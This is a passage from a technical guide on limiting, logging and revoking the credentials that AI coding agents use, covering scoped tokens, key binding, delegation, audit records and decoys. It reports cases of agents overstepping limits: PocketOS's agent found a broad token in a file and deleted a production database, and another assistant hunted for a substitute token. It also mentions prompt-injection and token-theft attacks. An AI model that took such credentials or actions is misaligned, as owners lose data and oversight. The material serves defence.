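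Railway, the provider, confirmed the main facts in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which doesn't name the customer. Tom's Hardware identifies it as PocketOS. The token was stored on the user's machine and gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that its interface didn't make the choice obvious. If the machine had held only a staging token, the agent could not have used it to delete the production volume.

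OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway says it has since recovered all the data. It also changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, as they already did in its dashboard.

Railway's newer MCP server issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and offers only predefined actions. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" is too strong, because the agent could still misuse an allowed action. It could also bypass the server and call the API with a token from a file, as PocketOS's agent did, so a new, narrow token helps little until someone removes the old, broad one.

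Neither Crane nor Railway suggests that anyone told the agent to use that token. NordLayer's customer saw similar behaviour when its assistant could not find a GitLab token. In both reports the agent hit a credential problem and looked for another way to finish the task. Two cases don't show how often agents do this, but they are a good reason to keep other credentials out of an agent's reach.

### Issuing a narrow credential

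Suppose the shop's agent runs in the cloud and needs access to the deployment service that performs migrations. Instead of storing a permanent token for it, the shop can set up an issuer, a server that creates tokens on request:

1. The platform that runs the agent gives its environment a signed statement of identity.
2. The environment sends this statement to the issuer, along with a token showing which developer asked for the work and a description of the access it wants.
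3. The issuer verifies both and checks its policy on what this agent may do for this developer.
4. The issuer returns a token limited to an action, a resource, an audience (the service that should accept it) and an expiry time.
5. The deployment service checks the issuer's signature and all four limits before it runs the migration.

The agent can ask for more than it needs, but the issuer's policy decides what it gets.

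The signed statement in the first step is a workload identity, which identifies a running program instead of a person. SPIRE issues these identities and replaces them automatically before they expire. Cloud providers can exchange them for temporary credentials, so the environment needs no stored secret and the bootstrap problem mostly goes away. Ganesan points out that workload identity fits developers' laptops poorly and doesn't provide for a human approver. It establishes which software is running but not whose task the software is doing.

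OAuth token exchange supplies the missing person. The program that wants access presents one token and receives another, and the exchange can cover both a subject, on whose behalf the program is acting, and an actor, the program itself. A simplified token for the shop's migration might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "developer@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "migration-agent" },
  "aud": "https://deploy.shop.example",
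  "scope": "migration:run",
  "script": "add_column.sql",
  "exp": 1796310000
}
```

The last number is the expiry time, 15:00 UTC on 3 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. Because the token identifies both the developer and the agent, the deployment service can let the developer run any migration but restrict the agent to scripts that a colleague has approved. If the token named only the developer, the service would have to treat them alike.

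A company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, can take part in the exchange and decide which applications an agent may reach. Ganesan notes that companies have begun to use this arrangement for agents and that MCP supports it. But the arrangement depends on the user's login session and provides no evidence of where the agent runs or how it stores its keys.

### Database accounts made for one job

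If the shop's PostgreSQL server accepts only passwords, the deployment service can create an account for a single migration:

```
CREATE ROLE migrate_4821 LOGIN PASSWORD 'example-only'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-12-03 15:00+00'
  CONNECTION LIMIT 1
  IN ROLE shop_owner;
```

The service logs in with this account, runs the script and then deletes the account. If the password ends up in a session log, anyone who finds it there the next day can't use it because the account no longer exists.

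PostgreSQL checks `VALID UNTIL` only when someone logs in with the password, so a session that is already open can continue past 15:00. This lets a slow migration finish, but it also lets an intruder who logs in at 14:59 stay connected.

The account is also more powerful than the job requires. PostgreSQL lets only a table's owner, or a member of the owning role, alter the table's structure. The temporary account therefore has to be a member of `shop_owner`, which lets it drop the orders table as well as add a column to it. The shop can narrow the account's access further by giving each group of tables a separate owner, but PostgreSQL's ordinary permissions have no setting for "may only add columns", so the shop still has to enforce that limit by checking the script itself.

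Creating accounts requires an administrative login, which could do more harm than the old migration password. The shop should therefore keep this login in the deployment service and away from the agent.

### Tokens for MCP servers

An MCP server often calls another service to do its work. If the shop's agent uses a remote MCP server to open pull requests, the agent tool sends the server a token, and the server then has to authenticate to GitHub. MCP's authorization specification forbids the server from simply forwarding the token it received. The server must accept only tokens meant for it, and it must get a separate token for any service it calls.

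Without the rule, one token could work at both the MCP server and GitHub. A dishonest or compromised server could then use the developer's token at GitHub for anything the token allowed, and GitHub would have no sign that the request came through an intermediary. With separate tokens, the one the agent tool sends to the server doesn't work at GitHub. The server still holds its own GitHub token, so that token's scope matters too.

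Dantuluri and Sundi credit MCP with preventing the reuse of a token at a different server, but find that it has no mechanism for narrowing a token each time one agent passes work to another, or for recording that chain of agents. The rule against reuse also does not apply to a local MCP server that reads a personal access token from its environment, which is still common.

### Binding a token to a key

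An audience limit does not stop a thief from using a stolen GitHub token at GitHub. To prevent that, the issuer can bind the token to a cryptographic key. In one standard method, DPoP, the program that requests the token creates a key pair and proves to the issuer that it has the private key. The issuer then puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each later request, the program signs a short statement that includes the web address, the HTTP method and the time. The service refuses the request unless the statement was signed with the private key that corresponds to the fingerprinted public key.

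A thief who finds only the token in a log can't produce the signature. Another method is mutual TLS, in which the program presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection and the service checks that the token belongs to that certificate.

Key binding would have made tokens stolen in an attack like Comment and Control much less useful, provided the private key stayed out of the agent's environment. If the token and the private key are in the same folder, malicious code can copy both. Keeping the key in hardware, as described earlier, prevents this.

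Binding protects against someone using a credential elsewhere. It wouldn't have helped in the GitHub MCP demonstration, because the agent with the legitimate token made all the calls, and it wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database if the agent could use the key as well as the token. Binding therefore complements a narrow scope but doesn't replace it. The service also has to support it, so the shop can require bound tokens at its own deployment service but can't add the protection to an outside service that accepts ordinary bearer tokens.

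### Delegation that can only narrow

A coding agent may delegate part of its work to another agent. For example, the shop's main agent could ask a helper to write the migration script. The helper needs to push a file to one branch but doesn't need the rest of the main agent's access. Attenuation means that each delegated token can keep or reduce its parent token's permissions but never add to them.

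Macaroons, a kind of token designed for this, enforce attenuation with a chain of HMAC values. An HMAC combines a secret key and some text into a short value that nobody can feasibly reverse. For the shop's repository, the chain might be:

```
s0 = HMAC(k,  "token 4821")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = shop/web")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "branch = add-column")
```

Only the issuer knows *k*, unless it shares the key with the service that checks the token. The main agent's token contains the identifier, the repository restriction and *s1*. To delegate, the main agent adds the branch restriction, computes *s2* and gives the helper the longer token, which contains *s2* but not *s1*. The helper can add further restrictions, but it cannot remove the branch restriction without *s1*, which it cannot work out from *s2*. The service that checks the token recomputes the whole chain from *k*, or asks the issuer to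 do so if it doesn't have the key, and then applies every restriction in the list.

This works without contacting the issuer at each delegation, but it restricts the helper only if the helper can't get the parent's token some other way. If both agents run under one account and the parent's token is in an environment variable, the helper can read that broader token and use it instead of its own.

Dantuluri and Sundi send each delegation through their broker, which issues a new token bound to the helper agent. Only the workload a token is bound to may delegate it. The broker withstood all 11 direct attacks they tried on its design, including attempts to remove a restriction and to delegate a token the caller didn't hold. Checking a token took about 2.6 microseconds and exchanging one about 5.4, so speed is no reason to share one broad token among several agents.

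Many agents probably share a credential, since common software for building them doesn't offer an alternative by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran scenarios in the agent framework LangGraph and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three limited what an agent or its helpers could do with their tools unless the developer added limits.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes signed tokens that combine attenuation with key binding. In its example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator lets a flight agent reserve seats worth up to $1,500 but not pay for them. The service that receives a token checks each delegation back to the traveller and rejects the token if any step added authority.

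This approach does not by itself cap total spending. If the coordinator gave four agents $1,500 each, every token would be narrower than the coordinator's own, but together they would allow $6,000. To prevent that, somebody has to keep a running total. Comparing permissions can also be difficult, as Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge when they call the test for attenuation domain-specific. For example, permission to edit the `migrations` folder is neither narrower nor wider than permission to push to the `add-column` branch. A checker would have to reject a change from one to the other or account for how the two overlap.

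### How much an expiry time limits a thief

Expiry is the easiest limit to apply, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a thief steals a token with lifetime *T* at a random moment before it expires and immediately starts making *r* requests a second. On average, half the lifetime remains, so the thief can expect to make *rT*/2 requests. For a one-hour token and five requests a second, that is 9,000 requests in 30 minutes.

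| Limit on the token | Average time left | Average number of requests | Most the thief could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 216,000 | 432,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 750 | 1,500 |
| 1 hour and 20 uses | 30 minutes | At most 20 | 20 |

If each token were limited to 20 uses, the thief would exhaust even an unused one in four seconds. To get the average down to 20 requests through expiry alone, the shop would need tokens that last eight seconds, which is too short for most real work.

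The calculation assumes that the theft happens at a random moment, which isn't always true. Malicious code in the agent's environment might copy a token as soon as it arrives and use it for the full hour, whereas a token found in a week-old transcript has already expired. Expiry is therefore very effective against forgotten copies in logs and settings files but much weaker against an attacker who is present while the agent works. The calculation also doesn't apply if the thief takes a refresh token.

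Limiting how many times a token can be used requires a reliable count. If several servers accept the token, they have to share the count, or a thief could use a token with a limit of 20 uses 20 times on each server. Retries after network errors also count toward the limit, so setting it too low will interrupt legitimate work.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of damage for some credentials. One request deleted PocketOS's volume. A limit of 20 uses would help against someone copying thousands of customer records one at a time, but it wouldn't protect a database from a token allowed to delete it.

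### Withdrawing access when a subtask ends

A token may last an hour when the agent needs it for only two minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named for this leftover access and presents PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools and removes such access. Before the task, someone writes a contract that lists the resources the agent may use from the start, the extra ones it may request, and the events that end each extra permission.

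In the paper's running example, an agent adds a timeout option to one file in a project and then has to change a second file that handles data formats. It can use the first file immediately. When it asks for the second, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and that grant. Once the relevant tests pass in a run that PORTICO itself launched, PORTICO withdraws the handle and rejects any further use of it. PORTICO ignores the model's own claims that the subtask is complete.

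Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs and made the same decisions until the subtask ended. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the comparator permitted all ten. In six further cases, a model was told to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter the Git repository or send data over the network. PORTICO blocked all six and the comparator blocked none.

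These results are clean partly because the comparator, by definition, doesn't withdraw permissions. They confirm that PORTICO's mechanism works, but Santos-Grueiro warns that they don't estimate how often attackers would succeed. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, agents with full access finished every task without breaking the contract, so PORTICO had no violations to prevent.

PORTICO's handles also control an agent's tools, but GitHub and PostgreSQL don't accept them as tokens, and the study didn't test databases. The shop could apply the same idea by having its deployment service end the agent's permission as soon as the migration succeeds. The permission to open a pull request could end when GitHub returns the pull request's number. This would work only if the agent had no other way to access those services. Withdrawing access also doesn't erase what the model has already read, such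 as a password in its context window.

### A design with hardware keys and signed mandates

*Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan's November 2026 design, combines many of these limits. It builds on passkeys, which let people sign in to websites with a private key kept on their device. A passkey made for one site doesn't work at another, and the browser determines which site the user is visiting. In the agent version, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys, and the software that launches the agent takes the service's address from the live connection. The model can request an action but can't choose the address that goes into the signature.

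| Key | Where it is kept | What it is for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The developer's passkey device | Signing mandates and approvals | Long-lived |
| Authenticator's identity key | Secure hardware | Identifying the authenticator | As long as the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | Secure hardware, with one key for each agent and service | Authenticating the agent to that service | On a laptop, until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key; in the cloud, one task |
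| Evidence key | Secure hardware, apart from the other keys | Signing records of actions | Replaced at intervals |

A mandate, signed with the developer's passkey, states which services the agent may use, what it may do there, when the permission expires and which actions need fresh approval. The shop's developer might sign one that lets the agent push to a branch and open a pull request in the shop's repository until the evening, but run a migration only after a separate approval.

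Before the agent can open the pull request, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a statement that includes the service's address, the action and a one-time challenge from the service. The service verifies the signature, checks the action against the mandate and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key. For the migration, the authenticator first sends a description to the developer's phone for approval, which covers only that action. If the agent delegates work, the helper gets a child mandate that must be a subset of the parent.

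Ganesan judges that the design would have contained the GitHub MCP attack, because the mandate would list the repositories the agent may use. That is right if the developer lists only the public repository. If the developer lists them all for convenience, the agent would have the same access it had in the demonstration. Ganesan also reached this judgement by reasoning about incident reports, since there is still no full implementation to attack.

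Services would also have to accept mandates. For those that don't, Ganesan allows the authenticator to get an ordinary token through a broker without exposing it to the model. The service can't enforce the mandate in that case, so the protection depends on the broker and on whatever permissions the service offers.

### The cost of narrow credentials

Many services don't offer permissions as narrow as a task needs. PostgreSQL's ownership rule is one example. Another is Railway's account, workspace and project tokens, which, as Abdelwahab describes them, differ in where they work but not in what they allow. A token for PocketOS's staging environment would have kept the agent out of production, but nothing in that description suggests it would have prevented deletions within staging. When a provider's permissions are too broad, the shop has to add its own checks in a broker or accept the extra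 access.

Developers also have to know in advance what a task will require, and PORTICO's tests give some idea of how often agents fail when developers get this wrong. With only the permissions listed at the outset, agents completed 21% of one set of coding tasks. When they could request more, they completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 of 185 under a fixed list of broader permissions. In another comparison, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when their permissions were never withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro attributes that gap to contracts that ended access too early or provided no way to restore it, and to models that didn't ask for a new grant. The paper doesn't report how long the contracts took to write.

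The shop could have the same problem if its migration had to fill in a new column for millions of old orders. A one-hour token might expire before the agent could check the result and open the pull request. The issuer could renew the token automatically, but then an intruder who controls the agent's environment could keep renewing it too. It would be safer to renew only while the deployment service reports that the migration is still running. PORTICO similarly requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval, before the model can reopen a closed permission.

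Asking a person each time risks approval fatigue instead. In the GitHub MCP demonstration, Claude Desktop required confirmation of individual tool calls by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Ganesan recognises this risk and limits fresh approvals to the actions listed in the mandate, but says that only studies with real users can show whether people read the requests carefully. At the shop, a developer used to approving every push might approve a migration just as quickly.

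## Recording who used which secret

Suppose in mid-March someone offers the shop's customer addresses for sale, and the shop wants to know whether December's migration had anything to do with it. An investigator must work out which secrets the agent could reach during that job, which it read and which it used. They also need to know which agent run was involved, who authorised it, what it connected to and what happened. A log line showing that the migration account connected at 14:12 helps with very little of this.

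### Reach, reading and use

An agent's access to a secret doesn't create a log entry until the secret is used, so the shop has to record which secrets the agent can reach when a run starts. The platform can list the names of the environment variables, folders and broker connections available to the agent, without their values. In a cloud sandbox this list can be nearly complete. On a laptop it will probably miss secrets in forgotten files, like the token PocketOS's agent found.

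Reading a secret and using it need separate audit events because either can happen without the other. With the AWS wrapper, for example, the read happens at the secrets manager and the login at PostgreSQL. A read with no login after it may mean that a process kept the password for later. A login with no read before it suggests that someone is using a copy, but this isn't always a reliable sign. The wrapper can get the password from a local program that caches it, so an ordinary migration might produce no new event at the secrets manager.

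*Secrets Manager audit logging*, from the small provider Thalassa Cloud, lists revealing a secret's value as a separate event from creating, changing or deleting the secret. This makes it easy to search for everyone who obtained the plaintext.

The log also has to include refusals. Suppose injected text tells the agent to fetch the administrator's password, the broker refuses nine requests, and the tenth succeeds because of a mistake in the rules. If the broker logs only successes, the attack looks like one ordinary read. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which an email tells an agent to forward a conversation to an attacker, and the attempt must appear in the audit trail whether or not the system blocked it. They also want users to be able to review and overturn refusals, so logged refusals can help a team find rules that are too strict.

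The main log doesn't include every refusal. The AWS hook that stops an agent from reading a secret directly blocks the call before it leaves the machine, so the secrets manager never receives a request to log. To record these refusals, the shop would need the hook to write its own log entry.

### A record of the migration

The shop's broker could write this entry after running the script:

```
{
  "event_id": "ev-90213",
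  "time": "2026-12-03T14:12:07Z",
  "event": "credential.use",
  "credential": "prod/shop-db",
  "fingerprint": "hmac-sha256:5b1e...",
  "agent": "migration-agent",
  "run": "4821",
  "requested_by": "developer@shop.example",
  "authority": "PR 318, approved by reviewer@shop.example",
  "target": "db.internal, database shop, table orders",
  "action": "run add_column.sql from commit 9c41e7a",
  "decision": "allowed",
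  "rule": "approved-scripts-only",
  "result": "ALTER TABLE succeeded",
  "previous": "sha256:c07d..."
}
```

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `event_id`, `time` | Identify the entry and show when the event happened |
| `event` | Separates using the password from reading it |
| `credential` | Gives the secret's internal name |
| `fingerprint` | Shows which value of the secret the broker used, without revealing it |
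| `agent`, `run` | Identify the agent and this particular job |
| `requested_by` | Names the person who asked for the work |
| `authority` | Points to the approval that permitted it |
| `target` | Identifies the server, database and table |
| `action` | Identifies the exact version of the script |
| `decision`, `rule` | Show whether the broker allowed the request, and why |
| `result` | Shows what PostgreSQL did with it |
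| `previous` | Links the entry to the one before it |

Each record needs separate fields for the broker's decision and PostgreSQL's result, because PostgreSQL can reject a script that the broker allowed. It also needs the commit, because someone could later change the script without renaming its file.

The audit table Turso suggests for its wrapper is much shorter. It contains the time, the names of the secrets, the command, the folder, the exit code and whether the command ran. It has no field for the agent's run or the person behind it, so two agents working in the same folder would be hard to tell apart. Surapani and colleagues would add to the shop's example what each tool returned and which earlier content influenced the action. They concede that the links to earlier content are the most expensive part to store and search. A shop with one agent and one approved script can probably do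 without these links.

### Identifying a secret without storing it

The internal name `prod/shop-db` is enough for most searches, but unlike the fingerprint, it stays the same when the shop changes the password. An investigator who finds a suspicious string in an old transcript can also use the fingerprint to check whether the string was the shop's password and when the broker used it.

A plain hash is a poor fingerprint for a password that a person chose. Anyone who has the log can hash likely passwords and compare them with the logged hash. If the password is eight lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a computer that tries a billion a second can try them all in three and a half minutes. The attacker can test guesses without logging in to PostgreSQL, so the server can't limit the attempts or raise an alarm. A keyed hash, such as the HMAC described earlier, prevents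 this as long as the key isn't stored with the log.

GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains that the log contains a SHA-256 hash of the token behind each action, along with the token's type and scopes. A plain hash like this is reasonable for long random tokens, since even 30 random letters and digits allow more than 10^53 possibilities, too many to guess. It also lets a company that finds one of its tokens in public compute the hash and search the log for every action taken with that token.

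According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, its secrets manager, Vault, hashes most strings in its log with HMAC-SHA256, a keyed hash. An investigator can use Vault to hash a known secret and then search the log for the result. But Vault writes numbers in plaintext, so a numeric code is protected only if the program sends it as a string. If an administrator disables an audit device (Vault's term for a log destination), nobody can compute matching hashes for its old entries any more.

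The search also requires the exact secret. HashiCorp's *How to Determine Hashed Values in Audit Logs* stores the value `my-secret-vault` in its worked example but then hashes `my-secret-value`. The two hashes differ, so a search for the second would not find the first. An investigator who made the same mistake could wrongly conclude that nobody had accessed the secret.

### Four places to keep a record

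| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tool | The prompt, the model's output and each tool call | What a script does once it is running; malicious code outside the tool |
| Broker | The caller, the request, the rule applied, refusals and often the result | Any use of a secret that bypasses the broker |
| Secrets manager | Requests to read, change or delete a secret | What happens to the secret afterwards |
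| Service | Logins and actions that reach it, from any machine | Earlier refusals; the agent's run and the person behind it, unless the caller supplies them |

Only the agent tool can record why the agent acted, for example that it had just read a bug report with a planted instruction. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes how companies can send prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot sessions to an outside log collector. This is safer than relying on a transcript on the laptop, which malicious code could edit. However, GitHub shortens entries over 1 MB, so part of a long session may be missing.

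AWS records every call to Secrets Manager in CloudTrail, its log of account activity. Vault can log almost every request and response, but auditing is off until an administrator enables it.

PostgreSQL can record the migration through pgAudit, an extension that adds audit entries to the database's ordinary log. The entries include the kind of command, the object affected and the statement itself, according to documentation from pgEdge, a PostgreSQL company. The extension must be configured as well as installed. AWS's *Reference for the pgAudit extension* lists "none" as the default setting on Amazon's hosted PostgreSQL, and with that setting pgAudit logs no database changes.

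If the shop has time to set up only one of these logs, it should probably start with the service's. A thief who copied the database password can log in from another computer without using the agent, the broker or the secrets manager, but still has to connect to PostgreSQL. The broker's log is the best second choice because it can link the login to a task.

### Telling the agent from its owner

Suppose the developer gives the agent a personal GitHub token that they also use from the command line. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields for the actor, the hashed token and the user agent, which is a short description that a program gives of itself. Simplified, three pull requests might appear like this:

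| Field | Developer, from the command line | Agent with the developer's token | Agent with its own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `actor` | `shop-developer` | `shop-developer` | `shop-migration-agent` |
| `hashed_token` | `A71...` | `A71...` | `F02...` |
| `user_agent` | `gh` | `gh` | `shop-broker run/4821` |

If the agent uses the developer's token, the log records their actions identically. If the agent then publishes private code, the log will attribute this to the developer, who has no good way to show otherwise. The developer could also publish the code and blame the agent. A second token under the developer's account would help, because the token hashes in the log would differ. A separate account for the agent is better, because it can also have narrower permissions.

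Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that have a valid credential but can't be traced to a task a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Their inference that about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability goes too far, because an organisation that can trace actions in most of its environments would still fall outside the 28%.

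A separate identity shows which agent acted but not on whose behalf. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes entries for Copilot that mark the actor as an agent, name the person who started the work and usually give a session number. GitHub presumably records none of this for another company's agent using an ordinary personal token, because it cannot tell that an agent is using the token.

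The shop can supply the missing link with a correlation number, a value that appears in every log entry about the same job. The broker creates run 4821 and attaches the number wherever it can:

- Vault records a correlation header from incoming requests.
- PostgreSQL can include the connecting program's name in each log line, as Postgres Weekly's *The Most-Neglected Postgres Feature?* explains, so the broker can connect as `run-4821`.
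- GitHub logs the user agent, which the broker can set as in the table above.

In March, an investigator could then search the logs for run number 4821 and put the entries in order. The broker has to set the number itself, because a program that connects directly to PostgreSQL could supply any run's number.

### Detecting changes to the log

An intruder who gets into the broker may try to edit its log. A hash chain makes this harder to hide by including in each entry a hash of the whole entry before it:

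| Entry | Event in run 4821 | Hash of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broker reads `prod/shop-db` | None |
| 2 | Broker refuses `export_customers.sql` | *h*₁ |
| 3 | Broker runs `add_column.sql` | *h*₂ |

Suppose the intruder changes the script's name in entry 2 to something harmless. Anyone checking the log recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets a value different from the *h*₂ in entry 3, so they know something has changed. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 no longer matches the entry before it.

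Deleting entry 3 leaves no such sign, because entries 1 and 2 still match and the log looks as if the broker had stopped after entry 2. The intruder can also change entry 2 and recompute the hash in entry 3, which produces a different but consistent log.

To detect either trick, the shop has to keep *h*₃, the hash of the latest entry, somewhere the intruder can't change it. If the log's chain of hashes later doesn't include *h*₃, someone has removed or rewritten part of the log. This protects only entries made before the latest hash was last copied elsewhere, so a broker that exports it once a day could lose up to a day of entries without anyone being able to prove it.

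Gaps in statement numbers are a weaker check. Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit* explains that pgAudit numbers statements in sequence, including those it doesn't log. A missing number may mean only that the organization chose not to log that kind of command.

CapSeal's broker keeps a chain of this kind. Jin and colleagues designed the chain to record when permissions are granted, used and revoked, and the broker can produce a proof that the chain is consistent. Because the broker makes the request itself, it can also record details of the response. But signing the entries is optional, and the prototype doesn't send hashes to an outside log, so an intruder who controls the broker's files might be able to delete the latest entries. The published tests didn't include an attempt to alter the log.

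Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* design keeps more of the evidence out of an intruder's reach. Each time the authenticator signs or refuses a request, it writes an entry and signs it with its evidence key. It replaces this key in a way that prevents someone who steals the current one from forging entries for earlier periods. Every signed request also carries the latest hash, so GitHub would receive a copy when the agent opened the shop's pull request. The authenticator also periodically registers the hash with a transparency service, whose receipts make later deletions detectable.

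An administrator could still stop the authenticator, so Ganesan adds a heartbeat, a signed message sent at regular intervals. Stopping the authenticator then leaves a gap in the messages. This should work if somebody outside the machine collects the heartbeats and notices when they stop.

In Ganesan's design, the authenticator writes each entry before the service acts, a limit that CapSeal's entries may avoid. An "allowed" entry for the migration wouldn't show whether PostgreSQL added the column or returned an error, so the shop would still need PostgreSQL's own log. Surapani and colleagues also point out that a signature can prove that someone's key approved a task, but not that the person understood or wanted every action that followed.

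### When the log can't be written

If the broker's disk fills up, the shop must either stop the migration or run it without a record. Once an administrator has enabled auditing, HashiCorp's Vault won't respond to a request unless it can write to at least one audit device. Otherwise an attacker could fill the disk and then read secrets without leaving a record.

This choice can cause outages. HashiCorp recommends a second audit device in case the first fails, but if one device hangs without returning an error, Vault waits for it even if the others are working. A slow connection to a log server could then stop every program that needs a secret from Vault.

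When logging fails, it is usually right to stop an agent's work on production, because a migration can wait an hour. The same rule would do much more harm if it applied to the password that the shop's website uses to take orders. The shop could let the website keep using a cached password during the fault while the broker refuses all requests from agents.

CapSeal's broker writes its log entry after it performs the action, so a crash between the two could leave a migration with no record. A broker can avoid this by writing one entry before it logs in to PostgreSQL and another when it gets the result. If the first entry has no matching result, the broker may have run the script, and someone should check the database. Vault similarly writes separate entries for a request and its response, with a shared identifier.

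### Secrets and personal data in the log

An audit log can end up storing secrets itself. For example, the `CREATE ROLE` command for the temporary database account described earlier contains the account's password, so if PostgreSQL logs the full statement, the password goes into the log. AWS's *Using pgAudit to log database activity* acknowledges that ordinary statement logging has this problem and says that pgAudit removes plaintext passwords.

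Even software that hashes secrets can fail to do so. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2024-18* (2024) disclosed that a faulty update had removed the hashing from some versions of Vault, which then wrote login tokens to the audit log in plaintext. HashiCorp told customers to update, search their logs and replace any credentials they found. An earlier HashiCorp notice, *HCSEC-2024-01* (2024), reported that in some versions, a setting that turns off hashing for one audit device could also put unhashed secrets in the logs of other devices. The shop could catch such faults by sending a fake password through the broker after each update and searching the log for it.

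Session logs are even riskier. If the agent opens a `.env` file containing the database password and the agent tool streams the session to a log collector, the collector's operator also has the password.

Session logs may also contain customers' names or a developer's private remarks. Surapani and colleagues recommend encrypting sensitive fields, restricting who may read the log and for what purpose, and managing how long it is kept. The shop could keep short entries like the one for run 4821 for several years and delete full transcripts after a few weeks. After the deletion, an investigator could still trace what the agent did but could no longer look up its reasons.

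Logs can also expire before anyone needs them. By default, AWS shows the last 90 days of CloudTrail events, while GitHub keeps audit log entries for 180 days, according to its *Review audit logs*. When the addresses appear for sale in mid-March, GitHub still has its entry for the December pull request, but the AWS console no longer shows who read the database password. To keep those events, the shop had to set up a permanent copy in advance.

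### Alarms and decoy credentials

A complete log does little good if nobody reads it promptly. Automatic rules can pick out a few events that deserve attention. Elastic's *First Time Seen AWS Secret Value Accessed in Secrets Manager* describes a rule that raises an alert when an identity reads a secret for the first time. The rule covers only successful reads, so an agent that tries to read ten secrets and is refused each time won't trigger it. It might also produce too many alerts if an organization creates a new identity for every job. The organization would then have to group those identities under one name for the agent.

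AWS describes an alarm for attempts to read a secret marked for deletion. No program should still need such a secret, so an attempt means either the organization forgot to update something or someone is trying old secret names.

A decoy credential applies the same idea on purpose. The shop creates a PostgreSQL account called `shop_admin_old` with no permissions, puts its connection string in a file that no program uses, and sets an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. An intruder who steals the file can't easily tell the decoy from a real credential without trying it. Because the account has no permissions, the decoy could also safely expose an agent that hits a permission error and goes looking for a more powerful account, as PocketOS's agent did.

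If the shop puts a different decoy in each place, an alarm also shows where the leak began. The shop might put one decoy in `.env`, another in the cloud agent's saved secrets and a third in an old session log. If someone tries the decoy from the session log, the shop knows that the log has leaked, along with any real passwords in it. Chen and colleagues traced leaks from skills in a similar way.

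A decoy raises no alarm when an intruder takes the real password and uses it straight away, or copies the whole file but hasn't yet tried anything in it. Decoys can also cause false alarms, because some secret scanners test the credentials they find. The shop therefore needs to keep a private list of its decoys and tell the people who respond to alarms where to find it.

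## Revoking and replacing a credential

When the decoy from the old session log sets off the alarm, deleting the log does not disable any real password the intruder has already copied from it. Several other steps that sound final also leave the password working.

### What still works after each step

| Step | What it ends | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a local copy | Access through that one file | Every other copy |
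| Logging out | The agent tool's use of its saved login | The database password, and often any copies of the login token |
| Stopping the agent | The process on that machine | Its credentials, and any helpers or jobs running elsewhere |
| Disabling the broker connection | New requests through the broker | The password, for anyone who connects to PostgreSQL directly |
| Revoking at PostgreSQL | New logins with that account | Sessions that are already open |

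Deleting one copy of a secret usually leaves others behind. In data from the second Shai-Hulud wave, GitGuardian found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. Deleting the session log also destroys evidence of what else leaked, so the shop should first save a copy of the log somewhere safe.

When a developer logs out, some agent tools only delete the token from their machine, as GitHub warns about Copilot CLI. Others also send the login server a request to end the session, which may stop copies of the token from working. Neither kind of logout affects a database password that the agent read from `.env`, because logging out applies only to the tool's own login.

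If the agent is doing damage, stopping it is the right first step because it then can't issue another command. But PostgreSQL may still finish the statement it was running when the agent's process died, and anyone who has stolen the password can still use it without the agent.

Disabling the broker connection is quick and easy to reverse. It is also nearly sufficient if the broker holds the only copy of the password, since a hijacked agent then has no other way to log in. It helps much less once the password is in a log, because only revoking the credential at the service that accepts it disables every copy.

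### Planned rotation

When the shop changes the password on schedule, it can keep the old one working until nothing needs it. PostgreSQL stores one password per account, so changing it in place would immediately lock out any program that still had the old one. The shop can avoid this by alternating between two accounts with the same permissions, `migrator_a` and `migrator_b`:

1. The secrets manager generates a password for `migrator_b` and stores it, without showing it to a person or an agent.
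2. The shop switches the broker and every other program that uses the password to the new account, and restarts any program that keeps the old password in memory.
3. It checks PostgreSQL's log for logins by `migrator_a`, and the list of open sessions for any that began earlier.
4. Once the old account is idle, the shop blocks it from logging in.
5. It tries to log in with the old password and confirms that PostgreSQL refuses.

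The third step takes the longest because it has to cover the least frequent user. A week of logs would miss a report that runs once a month. Blocking the account in the fourth step is safer than deleting it, because the shop can restore access with one command if the monthly report fails.

A refused login in the fifth step doesn't always mean the old password has stopped working. If the shop tests from a laptop that can't reach the database, the login fails either way. The test should run on a machine where the new account can log in. If a team changes only the password, the old account may also remain usable, because PostgreSQL can be configured to accept connections from certain addresses without checking a password.

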